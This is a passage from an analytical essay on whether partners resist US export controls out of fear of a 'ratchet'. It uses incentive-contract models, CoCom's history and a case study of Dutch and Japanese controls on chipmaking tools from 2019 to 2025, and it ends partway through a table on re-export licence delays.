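This calculation assumes that the ministry follows a fixed rule. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, studied a planner who can change the terms after seeing what the firm has done. In their two-period model, a firm is either efficient or inefficient, and only the firm knows which. The planner has to pay enough to keep an inefficient firm working, so an efficient firm that pretends to be inefficient makes an easy profit. If it produces a lot in the first period, it reveals that it is efficient, and the planner cuts its payment to the minimum in the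 second.

An efficient firm therefore compares the cost of holding back now with the discounted future profit that holding back would protect. If the cost is higher than that profit, the firm works at full capacity. If the cost is low enough, it hides its ability. In between, it does each with some probability. The planner can often get the firm to reveal its ability by paying a higher bonus in the first period than it would if there were no second period.

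Freixas and colleagues also show that the planner would do better by binding itself in advance to a schedule of future terms. They suggest that planners rarely do this because a planner who can set the terms can also change them, and a successor may not feel obliged to honour them. They also suggest that a full schedule is hard to draw up, especially if the planner expects to learn facts that should affect it.

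Much of this carries over to export controls. Washington cannot directly observe how much political trouble a control causes in The Hague or Tokyo, and a quick yes suggests that it causes little. American administrations change, and nobody in 2022 could have listed all the chips that would matter in 2026. Freixas and colleagues mention governments that bargain repeatedly and want a reputation for toughness so that they will face softer demands. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) uses a similar idea to explain why weak states so often defy threats from much stronger ones. Giving in would damage their reputation, and a strong state that recognises this can compensate them with side payments or ask for less. The theory concerns adversaries, so it applies to allies only by extension.

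The analogy with a factory is weaker in other respects. ASML publishes its sales to China, so the commercial cost of a control is largely public, and a partner that accepts one mostly reveals its political tolerance. A partner that fears the same rival as Washington may also welcome a further control, whereas a factory gains nothing from a higher target. The planning models also leave out how accepting a first request makes the next control easier to adopt, because the partner has to draft regulations and hire licensing staff. Washington might then ask for more simply because the partner can do more.

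A partner can also refuse later. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Tirole and Laffont, 1988) models an agent who may turn down the second period's terms. States have at least as much freedom, although refusing an ally can have serious consequences. Workers have a further protection in labour market competition, which nearly eliminated the tendency to hold back in an experiment reported in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011). States lack this protection, since the Netherlands cannot take its cooperation to a rival leading state and Washington cannot find another supplier of EUV machines. In this respect, states may have more reason to hold back than most workers do.

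### A request worth accepting on its own

Suppose a request is worth a net +2 to a partner, and a follow-up would be worth a net −4. The partner thinks a follow-up is 80 percent likely if it accepts now and 20 percent likely if it refuses.

Accepting: 2 − (0.8 × 4) = −1.2

Refusing: 0 − (0.2 × 4) = −0.8

The partner refuses, although the request would have been worth accepting on its own. If the leading state could credibly rule out a follow-up request, it would get the control it wanted and the partner would be better off by 2.

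More generally, a partner accepts if

g ≥ (a − b) × c

where g is the net value of the present request, c is the cost of the follow-up, and a and b are the chances of a follow-up after acceptance and after refusal. In the example, g is 2 and the right-hand side is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4.

The formula shows that a partner has reason to refuse only if accepting makes a follow-up more likely. If a follow-up is 80 percent likely either way, accepting is worth −1.2 and refusing −3.2, so the partner should take the +2 even if it expects ever-wider controls.

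The refusal in the example is also easy to reverse. The partner would accept if offered a side payment of more than 0.4, or if an assurance lowered the chance of a follow-up after acceptance to below 70 percent. A government that expected to leave office soon, and so counted later costs at half their value, would accept without either.

The example also assumes that the partner cannot escape the follow-up. Suppose instead that it could refuse the second request and lose 1 from American displeasure. Accepting the first request would then be worth 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, against −0.2 for refusing, so the fear of a ratchet would no longer change its choice. With these probabilities, the follow-up has to reduce the partner's payoff by more than about 3.3 before refusing the first request becomes the better choice. A ratchet therefore deters partners mainly when they expect that saying no later will be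 very hard.

Unequal discretion can lead a partner to refuse even without a follow-up. Suppose the +2 consists of a security gain of 6 and costs of 4, and there is a 40 percent chance that the leading state will let its own firms resume sales, which would destroy the security gain. A partner that has to keep its restriction anyway can expect (0.6 × 6) − 4 = −0.4, so it would refuse. If it could drop the restriction as soon as the leading state did, it could expect 0.6 × (6 − 4) = 1.2, so it would agree.

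### The argument, premise by premise

The ratchet argument combines these patterns into an explanation of how partners behave:

1. Controls widen over time.
2. A partner that accepts one request makes a larger request more likely.
3. The leading state keeps its freedom to license or loosen for its own firms.
4. Partners foresee this.
5. Partners therefore delay, comply minimally or hedge, for example by helping their firms do without American parts.

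The obvious reply to premise 1 is that control lists have also shrunk, sometimes quickly. CoCom's history provides the best test of this.

One objection to premise 2 is that a sequence of requests does not show that accepting the earlier ones caused the later ones. Washington may keep returning to the Netherlands because ASML makes machines that China needs, and it might have pressed harder if the Dutch had refused. In that case b would be larger than a, and a partner that looked ahead would accept sooner. The most direct evidence is the Dutch and Japanese experience with repeated requests since 2019.

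Premise 3 is hard to dispute as a description, since Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025 and had allowed its sale again by August. The better objection is that it leaves out partners' own rules and licensing. American rules have generally been broader than those of partners, so an American licence may restore only part of the sales that American firms had given up. Partners also have discretion over licences and seldom publish how they use it.

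Premise 4 is open to doubt because ministers have elections to win and may choose whatever causes the least trouble this year. Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* finds that allies seem willing to restrict militarily sensitive goods but worry about an ever-broader regime. That worry shows some foresight, but it doesn't establish that allies base their decisions on it.

The most serious difficulty is with the argument's conclusion, because a government that only wanted to protect its exporters would behave the same way. War on the Rocks noted that Japan and the Netherlands never copied the American ban on citizens working in advanced Chinese chip factories. Either fear of a ratchet or a wish to keep servicing customers could explain that. The two motives should lead to different responses if Washington offers a binding limit on its future requests. The offer should matter to a government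 that fears a ratchet but hardly at all to one protecting current sales, because the limit does nothing for this year's exports.

### The small yard and its widening

Biden administration officials presented the controls on China as narrowly targeted. Sullivan (2023), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, called the policy "a small yard and high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies and ordinary trade in everything else. This effectively assured partners that the cost would be limited. But the boundaries were unclear from the start. Triolo notes that officials also wanted as large a lead over China as possible and counted AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and green technology, as well as chips, among their security concerns.

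In October 2023 BIS extended licence requirements to 43 more countries and added several dozen chipmaking technologies and materials to its list. In December 2024 it added 24 more types of chipmaking tools and, for the first time, high-bandwidth memory. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have restricted AI chip exports to all but 18 close allies, according to ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025). A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno, "Every day I fought a battle to restrict the size of the yard", and said that the Defense Department, the armed forces and other agencies were all pushing to expand it.

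Washington has also pulled back some controls. The Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule. In September 2025 it extended controls to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies, then suspended that rule for a year after China responded with sweeping restrictions on rare earths. CSIS found in 2026 that Washington had in effect paused all export-control actions that might affect China since trade talks in Busan in October 2025. BIS has since acted again with the remote-access rule that Morrison Foerster describes, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Four years is too short to show whether the growth or the reversals will last, but CoCom's lists cover a much longer period.

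### Why CoCom's controls grew

*Hard Then, Harder Now* identifies three pressures that widened CoCom's controls. One was the difficulty of separating a rival's army from its economy. After the Korean War began, and again after the invasion of Afghanistan, American officials wanted to weaken the whole Soviet "war economy" and pressed other members to follow. The Bucy Report, written for the Pentagon in 1976, argued that controls should focus less on finished products and more on the know-how and key equipment needed to make them. It described even ordinary commercial computers as a danger, because their widespread use would make Soviet society better prepared to exploit advanced technology.

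Another pressure came from the use of controls to respond to Soviet conduct. Presidents Carter and Reagan restricted goods that CoCom allowed, including oil and gas equipment, after events such as the Polish crisis. Other members objected to CoCom being turned into a political instrument. But the State Department sometimes favoured easing controls to win Soviet agreement on arms.

Domestic politics added to the growth. Members of Congress publicised sales that had gone wrong, such as the sale of Western equipment to a Soviet factory whose trucks carried troops into Afghanistan. An official who refused a harmless sale ran no comparable risk of bad publicity. In the 1980s the Defense Department insisted on controlling personal computers that were sold all over the world.

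All of these pressures have modern counterparts. China's policy of sharing technology between its civilian and military industries makes almost any advanced firm a plausible target. Washington also put six Chinese aerospace firms on the Entity List after a spy balloon crossed the United States in 2023.

### How CoCom's lists shrank

If the pressures had worked unopposed, CoCom's lists should have grown for 45 years. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, the 1979 congressional study, reproduces an estimate of the number of items under embargo:

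| Date of count | Items under embargo | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 | – |
| November 1951 | 270 | +184 |
| January 1952 | 285 | +15 |
| March 1954 | 265 | −20 |
| August 1954 | 170 | −95 |
| March 1958 | 181 | +11 |
| July 1958 | 118 | −63 |
| August 1965 | 161 | +43 |
| September 1969 | 156 | −5 |
| September 1972 | 151 | −5 |
| March 1976 | 149 | −2 |

The list more than tripled in just over two years. Members then removed 95 items, over a third of the total, between March and August 1954, and another 63 between March and July 1958. The number of items rose again in the early 1960s, then gradually fell. In 1976 it was about half its peak but still well above where it started.

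These numbers are rough because CoCom kept its list secret, and the researchers pieced the counts together from published national lists and private interviews. An item could be one machine or a whole class of machines, so members could widen a control by redrafting an entry without changing the count. Most later changes rewrote technical descriptions to keep up with technology. The slow decline after 1965 is therefore weak evidence of how much trade the controls covered, but the cuts of 1954 and 1958 are too large to be explained by redrafting.

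Members also loosened the embargo by granting exceptions, whose annual value grew from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. American firms accounted for about half of the requests, partly because they led in computers, which were among the most common listed goods. European officials thought this hypocritical, because the United States wanted a strict embargo more than any other member did. Their objection was an early version of the complaint about unequal discretion.

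The series ends before the controls tightened again. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, members agreed to stop requesting exceptions for it. Wallerstein and Snyder's *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* describes how the Reagan administration then widened American controls, gave the Defense Department more influence over licences and pressed other members to apply the common list more strictly.

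Even this tightening did not last. CoCom eased its terms for China in 1985. Members repeatedly raised the performance thresholds for computers, which lifted controls on machines that had become commonplace. In June 1990, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), they agreed to replace the industrial list with a new "core list" and to treat Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia more leniently. They closed CoCom down in 1994.

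### What made loosening possible

The largest reductions came when the danger seemed to be receding. They came in the 1950s, after the fighting in Korea ended and relations with Moscow eased, and in 1990, after communist governments in Eastern Europe collapsed.

A lower threat gave members a reason to loosen controls, but CoCom's unanimity rule made that difficult. Washington could block the removal of an item as readily as a partner could block an addition. In 1977 the committee rejected 31 requests for exceptions, and the United States had objected to 30 of them. Wallerstein and Snyder conclude that Washington tended to accept gradual change only under severe pressure from its allies. That pressure had some effect because membership was voluntary and no member had a legal duty to obey.

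Regular reviews gave the partners an occasion to apply it. Both sharp falls in the 1950s came in years when members reviewed the list. Five later reviews, between 1961 and 1975, produced no similar fall, so a review was evidently not enough without a change in the threat or in American policy.

American exporters also wanted looser rules. By 1985 Congress had evidence that they were losing sales to foreign rivals that faced lighter controls, and it ordered some relaxation for less advanced goods. A National Academies panel later estimated that controls cost the American economy about $9.3 billion in 1985. News of the Toshiba and Kongsberg sales broke two months after the panel reported and, according to Wallerstein and Snyder, ended any serious prospect of liberalisation under Reagan.

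Premise 1 is therefore false as a general law. It is more accurate to say that controls widen quickly in a crisis and shrink later, when the threat declines and partners and exporters push for it. A partner still has something to fear, because a government that restricts sales to China today does not know when, or whether, that rivalry will subside, whereas the Cold War eased several times and then ended. Also, when CoCom's members cut the common list, the change applied to all of them, so a Dutch or Japanese firm could return to the market at the same time as its American competitors.

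## Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking tools, 2019 to 2025

The ratchet argument's second premise is that accepting one request leads to a larger one, and it is easiest to test on the Netherlands. American officials first wanted the Dutch government to stop sales of EUV machines to China, then of the newest DUV machines, then of older ones. They also wanted ASML to stop repairing machines it had already delivered. Japan faced similar requests from 2022, but the Dutch decisions are easier to follow because members of parliament kept asking ministers to explain them.

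### The EUV licence of 2019

In July 2019 American officials persuaded the Dutch government to cancel a licence for EUV equipment going to SMIC, China's most advanced maker of processors, according to Reuters reporting cited in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. The Dutch government needed no new rule, because EUV machines were already on the Wassenaar list and ASML could not export one without a licence. ASML could still sell DUV machines to China.

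In December 2020 BIS put SMIC on the Entity List, cutting it off from American tools needed only for chips of 10 nanometres and below. That month the Dutch cabinet adopted its own framework for judging exports of chip technology. *Wapenexportbeleid* (2022), a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, lists the framework's aims as keeping Dutch goods out of weapons and other unwanted uses, avoiding strategic dependence, and preserving Dutch technological leadership. It adds that the government can weigh these aims differently over time. The Dutch government therefore had its own grounds for tightening controls well before July 2022, when Bloomberg reported that Washington wanted ASML to stop selling China other key machines. Members of the Tweede Kamer raised that report with the government in the autumn.

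### The American rules of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 BIS restricted sales of chipmaking tools to China before the Netherlands or Japan had agreed to do the same. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* gives two reasons for moving first. Chinese chipmakers were buying tools as fast as they could in expectation of controls, and Washington wanted to prove that it would not ask allies to bear costs it would not bear itself. The risk was that Dutch and Japanese firms would backfill the lost American sales. CSIS estimated that China would probably need decades to replace the American tools by itself, but might recover within a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

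Washington wanted both governments to promise that their firms would not take over the sales American toolmakers had given up. The firms would lose only future business that the American rules had just created. Washington also wanted both governments to stop exports of advanced lithography machines to China. Those exports were existing business, and Dutch and Japanese companies held more than 99 percent of the world market for the main lithography machines in 2019, so American firms had almost no stake in them.

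In the December 2022 letter, the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, called the October rules unilateral and said her government was discussing with Washington their effect on fair competition. That month BIS also put SMEE, China's leading lithography company, on the Entity List. CSIS thought this probably helped win over the Dutch and Japanese, presumably because SMEE was the firm best placed to replace their machines in China and now had less access to foreign parts.

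### The January 2023 understanding and the rules that followed

In late January 2023 the three governments reached what some officials preferred to call an "understanding", because some details remained unsettled. They published no text, probably to make Chinese retaliation less likely. People familiar with the talks told CSIS that the understanding covered advanced lithography and included a promise not to backfill. CSIS inferred that the governments had set the threshold at immersion DUV machines, which print through a layer of water between the lens and the wafer for a finer image.

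The law firm Mayer Brown (2023) noted that Japan's trade ministry had still announced nothing at the end of February. The ministry published its plans in March and began enforcing them in July, nine months after the American rules. Schreinemacher announced the Dutch measure on 8 March in another letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023). She promised a "surgical" choice of technologies, including the most advanced immersion DUV and deposition machines. The Dutch rule took effect on 1 September, almost eleven months after the American ones.

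The Dutch rule identifies immersion machines with a formula for the smallest feature a machine can print:

feature size = 0.25 × wavelength of the light ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures the width of the cone of light that the lens focuses on the wafer. The rule covers a machine if the result is 45 nanometres or less and the machine also passes a precision test. Immersion machines typically use 193-nanometre light and have an aperture of 1.35, which gives a result of about 36 nanometres. Without water the aperture cannot exceed 1, so a dry machine using the same light gives a result of at least 48 nanometres and needs no licence.

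The precision test concerns overlay, which is how accurately a machine lines up a new pattern with one it has already printed. The 2023 rule covered machines with an overlay error of 1.50 nanometres or less. This included ASML's NXT:2000i and later models, but not two older immersion models, the 1970i and 1980i, which were slightly less precise.

The Dutch government also promised to judge licence applications case by case, and it expected 24 at first and 20 a year afterwards. The United States, by contrast, applied a presumption of denial to Chinese-owned factories. In its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023), ASML said it expected no material effect on its finances.

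### The American claim over older DUV machines

On 17 October 2023, 46 days after the Dutch rule took effect, the US Bureau of Industry and Security claimed authority over ASML's 1970i and 1980i machines as well. Its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) removed the de minimis threshold for such machines, so even a small amount of controlled American content brought one under American law. American officials later told ASML that the restriction applied only to a limited number of advanced factories.

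Companies had already complained to BIS about its acting without partners in 2022. BIS replied that the danger was too urgent to wait and that it was acting "in anticipation of formal multilateral regime adoption". However, Schreinemacher had told parliament in March that Wassenaar was unlikely to agree.

Dutch members of parliament questioned the minister a week after the American announcement, during the Tweede Kamer's question hour (*Vragenuur*). Amhaouch, a Christian Democrat, recalled earlier briefings in which the threshold had been about 25 percent, and complained that Washington was changing the rules in the middle of the match. Hammelburg, of the liberal party D66, said that the Netherlands had made clear agreements with the Americans, who were now going much further on their own. The minister answered that Washington had informed her only in outline. She said it had made a different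 security analysis from the Dutch one and was free to act on it. She would not say whether she had objected.

The Dutch government then became stricter about machines already on its own list. On 1 January 2024, ASML disclosed in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) that the government had partly revoked a licence for two newer models, the 2050i and 2100i, which affected a small number of Chinese customers. According to Bloomberg's anonymous sources, cited by the trade publication Computable, American officials had pressed the Dutch to stop the last deliveries of 2023. Schreinemacher's successor, Van Leeuwen, would not tell parliament whether Washington had asked for the revocation or promised anything in return. The written answers, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Zeedijk* (2024), do confirm that the government had granted a few licences to export advanced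 tools to China.

### Why The Hague tightened its rules to regain control

On 7 September 2024 the Netherlands began to require its own licences for the 1970i and 1980i. The *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (Staatscourant, 2024) raised the overlay limit from 1.50 to 2.40 nanometres. BIS had revised its own rules two days earlier, and the Dutch text adopted American wording on lithography, according to Sterling's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*. ASML would now apply to The Hague instead of Washington for licences to export these machines.

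A government in this position can have good reason to add a restriction. Suppose Chinese factories want ten of the older machines, and Washington would approve two sales while The Hague would approve five. If The Hague puts the machines on its own list, its rules become formally stricter, but exports rise from two to five. If the two governments would make identical decisions, sales stay the same but The Hague regains the final say. Dutch companies also have less paperwork, and Sterling reports that ASML had struggled to keep up with separate American and Dutch requirements.

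The effect on trade appears to have been small. The Dutch government expected nine extra applications at first and five a year after that, and ASML forecast no effect on its earnings. The new trade minister, Reinette Klever, gave a different reason for the change, saying that technological advances had increased the security risk of exporting these machines. That may be true, but only eleven months earlier the government had reached a different conclusion from Washington's.

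The Dutch government gave up the excuse that the restriction was American when it took this authority. China's commerce ministry expressed "dissatisfaction" and accused Washington of coercing other countries, according to *China condemns Dutch move to copy US export rules* (van Gerven, 2024).

It is also hard to reverse, and it comes closer than any other Dutch measure to a one-way ratchet in law. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) cites the American regulation that lets the company apply to The Hague, which it can do only because the Netherlands now controls the machines itself. If The Hague took the 1970i off its list, sales to the factories covered by the American rule would need an American licence again. The Netherlands can therefore tighten its control, but it cannot free those sales by removing it.

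### Requests to stop servicing

Members of parliament also asked in September 2024 whether the government would let ASML's licences for spare parts expire, after Bloomberg reported that new Dutch curbs were coming. Klever insisted in reply that Dutch policy controls exports but does not restrict them, and gave no details of licences for particular destinations (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van de leden Kamminga en Martens-America*, 2024).

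The Dutch foreign ministry told Reuters that the licence requirement extended to software and technology developed specially for listed machines, which now included the older models (AJOT, *ASML needs licence to service some equipment in China, Dutch government says*, 2024). It indicated that the government was not planning further limits on servicing. The Dutch position fell short of the end to maintenance that the second Trump administration later sought.

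In 2025 a Dutch broadcaster asked ASML about parts going to Chinese chipmakers. ASML (2025) answered that the parts were older, generic items that needed no licence, and that a supplier could not judge which Chinese factories governments ought to restrict. It added that China could buy advanced chips from Nvidia as far as the American government allowed.

### The December 2024 rules and the exemption

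On 2 December 2024 BIS widened its controls again, adding eight entries to its control list and revising eight others, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). The extended FDPR exempted machines shipped from Japan and the Netherlands, so Tokyo and The Hague kept the authority that the Netherlands had lost in October 2023 and later won back.

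Six weeks later the Netherlands published another expansion of its own controls, effective 1 April 2025. The new list, Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), added more deposition machines, cleaning equipment, tools that find defects or measure alignment, and software for designing DUV patterns. It also covered equipment that raises the output of a listed lithography machine by 1 percent or more, which limits the upgrades a supplier can offer existing customers.

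The Netherlands already had its exemption, so it did not need the new list to recover lost authority. It may have promised the list in exchange for the exemption, or it may have shared Washington's view of the technology. The Dutch government cited only "the latest technological insights" and public security.

In November 2025 part of the Dutch list, including the most precise immersion DUV machines, moved to the European Union's common list. The older models and most of the tools added in January stayed under national rules, as Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025) sets out. The Dutch government had wanted European backing since 2023. It now shares the controls on the machines that moved with 26 other countries, but it can no longer remove them from the list by itself.

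| American move | Next Dutch or Japanese measure | Time until it took effect | What stayed outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request about EUV, 2019 | Dutch government cancels a licence, July 2019 | – | All DUV machines |
| Rules of 7 October 2022 | Japanese rule, July 2023; Dutch rule, 1 September 2023 | 9 months; 11 months | Older immersion machines (Dutch rule) |
| Claim over older machines, 17 October 2023 | Dutch licences for the same machines, 7 September 2024 | 11 months | Dry DUV machines |
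| Rules of 2 December 2024 | Longer Dutch list, 1 April 2025 | 4 months | Generic spare parts |

### Stockpiling and sales to China

These delays gave Chinese buyers time to stock up. The Dutch government announced its first rule 177 days before enforcing it, and the mid-2023 surge in China's tool imports came during that period. American officials added to the incentive to stockpile by saying from 2022 that they would update their controls every year. By contrast, the Dutch rule of September 2024 took effect the day after publication.

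CSIS compared company accounts for 2016 to 2024 and found that sales in China had grown faster than sales elsewhere at the three largest American toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. The same was true of ASML and the Japanese firms Tokyo Electron and Advantest. This growth alone is weak evidence of stockpiling, because it began before the controls and China was also subsidising a huge expansion of ordinary chip production. The sellers' comments are stronger evidence. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition machines, said that Chinese chipmakers were struggling to "digest" all they had bought and would probably buy less soon. CSIS took this to mean that many machines had not yet been installed. A month later a Lam Research executive also described Chinese customers building up inventories.

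American companies could also avoid US controls by shipping from other countries. In 2016 the three large American toolmakers sold about 1.1 times as much equipment in China as the United States exported there directly. The ratio rose to 1.5 in 2020 and 3.1 in 2024, as the firms shipped more from factories in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. Industry sources told CSIS that much of the shift began as a legal way around controls that applied only to goods leaving the United States. Washington therefore had reason to extend its rules abroad regardless of what its partners did.

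### Did each concession bring the next request?

On one reading, each Dutch concession became the starting point for the next American request. The requests moved down ASML's product range, from EUV to the newest DUV machines and then to the older ones. The timing in 2023 fits this reading especially well. The Hague adopted a carefully limited rule, and within seven weeks Washington claimed jurisdiction over the machines that the rule had left out.

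On the other reading, Washington was responding to Chinese adaptation and to gaps that partners had left. SMIC and other Chinese firms had learned to make advanced chips on DUV machines by multipatterning, which means exposing each wafer many times. The 1970i and 1980i are suitable for this, so their omission from the controls mattered more as the technique improved. Buyers who lose access to the best machine will turn to the next best, which would also lead Washington to request controls on progressively less advanced machines. Stockpiling could explain the interest in servicing, because a ban on new sales does little about machines already in China, whereas a ban on repairs would gradually put them out of use.

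A 2021 recommendation also supports this second reading. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, urged the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to adopt a presumption of denial for both EUV and immersion DUV machines. As quoted by CSIS, the commission made no exception for older immersion models and wanted to limit Chinese firms' ability "to repair or replace existing equipment". The main requests of 2022 to 2025 had therefore been proposed before the Netherlands and Japan accepted any control on DUV machines. However, the commission did not set policy, and it wrote after the Dutch concession on EUV, so its advice cannot show what Washington would have wanted if The Hague had refused in 2019.

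The second reading is less reassuring to partners than it first appears. In the December 2024 rule, BIS justified the new controls partly by pointing to China's efforts to build more factories and finance its own toolmakers. Any country cut off from foreign tools would do the same. If each response to a control justifies another control, partners would face a list ratchet without a demand ratchet: the list can keep growing even if no partner's consent made a further request more likely.

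The text of the January 2023 understanding would be the most useful evidence for deciding between the two readings. If Washington agreed to leave the older machines alone, its October controls broke that agreement. If the text left the matter open, Washington was filling a gap. American planning papers from 2022 could show whether officials already intended to ask for controls on the older machines and an end to servicing. It would also help to know whether Washington has sought controls on tools that neither helped China adapt nor competed with restricted American products, since only the first reading predicts such requests.

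If concessions invite further demands, a government that concedes less should face fewer of them. South Korea had adopted no matching controls, but the December 2024 rules still covered it. This suggests that refusing a first request probably does little to protect a partner from further controls. The comparison is imperfect because South Korea makes different products and depends more on China. Still, it may help explain why the Netherlands kept adopting controls after October 2023, even though its parliament had seen Washington go beyond what the two governments had agreed.

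## What partners and American firms regard as unfair

Dutch members of parliament complained in October 2023 that Washington was changing the rules partway through. American toolmakers complain that they gave up Chinese customers whom their Dutch and Japanese competitors still serve. Both groups call the arrangement unfair, but by different standards, and a change that satisfied one could make the other angrier.

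### Four standards of fairness

Equal burden means that each country gives up about as much as the others, usually in proportion to its sales or the size of its economy. Equal rules means that firms in every participating country face the same prohibitions and licensing policy. Equal standing means that the leading state trusts a partner's officials to enforce a shared control and does not restrict the partner's own access to technology as though it were a suspect. A say in the decision means that partners can change a control before it takes effect, not just hear about it in advance.

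Suppose the United States and a partner both forbid their firms to service machines in advanced Chinese factories. The wording is identical, so the ban meets the standard of equal rules, but the burden is unequal. American firms lose $200 million of their $20 billion in annual sales, or 1 percent, while the partner's firms lose $500 million of their $5 billion, or 10 percent. The governments could even out the burden by letting the partner's firms keep servicing older machines, but then the rules would differ and American firms would object.

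If Washington also requires the partner's engineers to obtain American licences, while American engineers need none from the partner, the partner lacks equal standing. If Washington wrote the ban alone and sent it to the partner the evening before publication, the partner also had no say in it. A side payment of $450 million would reduce the partner's loss to 1 percent of sales, but it would not address the unequal licensing rules or the lack of consultation.

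### What experiments show about unfair offers

Governments have reason to call a request unfair even when they don't think it is, so their complaints are weak evidence that fairness affects what they do. In experiments, researchers can vary the terms of a deal and observe how people respond.

Joshua Kertzer and Brian Rathbun, in *Fair Is Fair* (2015), combined a laboratory bargaining game with archival research on British, French and German diplomacy between the world wars. They distinguished "prosocial" bargainers, who care about both sides' results, from "proself" bargainers, who care only about their own. Prosocial bargainers pressed their advantage less, which helps explain why some pairs of negotiators avoided breakdown. But when the other side was consistently selfish, prosocial bargainers retaliated and behaved like proselfs. A well-disposed ally might similarly tolerate one lopsided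 request but resist after several.

Brad LeVeck and colleagues, in *The Role of Self-Interest in Elite Bargaining* (2014), studied people closer to those who make policy. Their 102 participants came from government and business and averaged 21 years' experience in international diplomacy or policy strategy. They played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leaves both with nothing, so a player who cared only about money would accept any positive amount. The experienced participants rejected low offers more often than students or members of the public did.

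Voters also seem to care how countries share costs. Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve (2013) asked people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States about hypothetical climate agreements with different terms. Support was higher for agreements that cost less, included more countries, and divided the costs according to a familiar principle of fairness.

A model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999 shows how this dislike of unfairness could change a partner's decision. If a deal gives the partner x and gives the leading state a larger amount y, the partner values it at

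x − α(y − x)

where α measures how much the partner minds being behind. Suppose joining a control is worth 2 to the partner and 6 to the leading state, refusing leaves both with nothing, and α is 0.6. The partner values joining at 2 − (0.6 × 4) = −0.4, so it refuses a deal that would have made it better off. A side payment of 0.2 is enough to reverse the decision, because it raises the partner's gain and narrows the gap at the same time.

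None of these experiments involved export controls or sanctions, and the effect may be weaker among governments. A player who rejects an offer gives up a small sum, whereas a minister who rejects a control may make the country less safe. The weaker side in the ultimatum game can also destroy the deal, but a partner often cannot, because Washington can apply the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to the partner's firms anyway.

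A partner that resents a control might still join it but enforce it less well. In 1987, a National Academies panel warned that controls partners strongly objected to would gradually weaken compliance with the whole system.

### Who received CoCom's exceptions

CoCom's unanimity rule gave every member a say, and in principle the members also had equal rules. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* includes a count, for 1974 to 1977, of what happened to their requests for exceptions:

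| Year | All requests | Approved | Rejected | American requests | American requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | 567 | 0 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 | 798 | 0 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 | 457 | 0 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | 419 | 0 |

Members had withdrawn the remaining requests or were still waiting for an answer. Over the four years the committee rejected 101 requests, none of them American. In 1976 and 1977 together, it approved 90 percent of American requests and 73 percent of other members' requests. Pending requests accounted for slightly less than half of the difference, and rejections and withdrawals accounted for the rest.

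These figures do not prove favouritism. Several departments in Washington reviewed American applications before they reached Paris and could stop a doubtful sale early. A government that sent every application on to CoCom would have had more rejections even if the committee treated everyone alike.

The American share of exceptions also depends on the measure. American firms accounted for about half of approved exceptions over the decade, but 42 percent of all requests from 1974 to 1977. By value, their share of approvals was 44 percent in 1976 and 26 percent in 1977. The average American exception in 1977 was worth about $154,000, compared with about $332,000 for other members. Computers, in which American firms led, made up more than half of the value approved in each year from 1974 to 1977.

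CoCom approved roughly 7,200 exceptions from 1971 to 1978, with 4,423 between 1971 and 1975 and between about 800 and 1,050 in each of the next three years. (Another table in the same study puts approvals for 1977 at 886, but only 836 is consistent with the total number of requests.) Some later accounts describe thousands of exceptions a year, which is too high for the 1970s. Annual numbers may have been higher in the 1980s, when American firms' requests increasingly concerned China.

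The counts also leave out sales that needed no request. GAO's *Export Controls* (1979), a report by Congress's auditors, found that members could export spare parts, low-value goods and less advanced listed items just by notifying the committee. The less advanced items alone came to about $100 million a year, compared with about $200 million for formal exceptions. Members were supposed to report these sales monthly, but their reports arrived 18 months late on average, so no member could easily check whether the others were following the rules. American officials barely looked at the reports.

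Many people abroad took the large number of American requests for permission as a sign that the United States wanted to get into communist markets first, while Americans took it as a sign that their firms asked permission when others did not bother. The National Academies panel looked for evidence that Washington used the process for commercial advantage and found none. Bown describes a related suspicion in the 1980s, that American officials worded the list to cover European and Japanese products but not American ones. Such a list would apply the same rules to every country but put most of the burden on partners.

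### American licences for goods already in Europe

Partners objected more strongly to American re-export licences, which CoCom had never agreed to. If a French firm wanted to sell the Soviet Union a machine containing controlled American parts, it needed approval from Washington as well as from Paris and CoCom. No other member demanded such licences. GAO reported that more than a quarter of the exception requests other members submitted in 1977 involved goods that needed one.

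The auditors examined 76 requests that CoCom had resolved in the second half of that year. The 28 that needed an American re-export licence took an average of 188.7 days, and the other 48 took 57.1 days. This comparison exaggerates the delay in a typical case, because the auditors included every rejected or withdrawn request but only a fifth of the ordinary approvals:

| Type of request | With a US re-export licence | Without one |
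|---|---|---|
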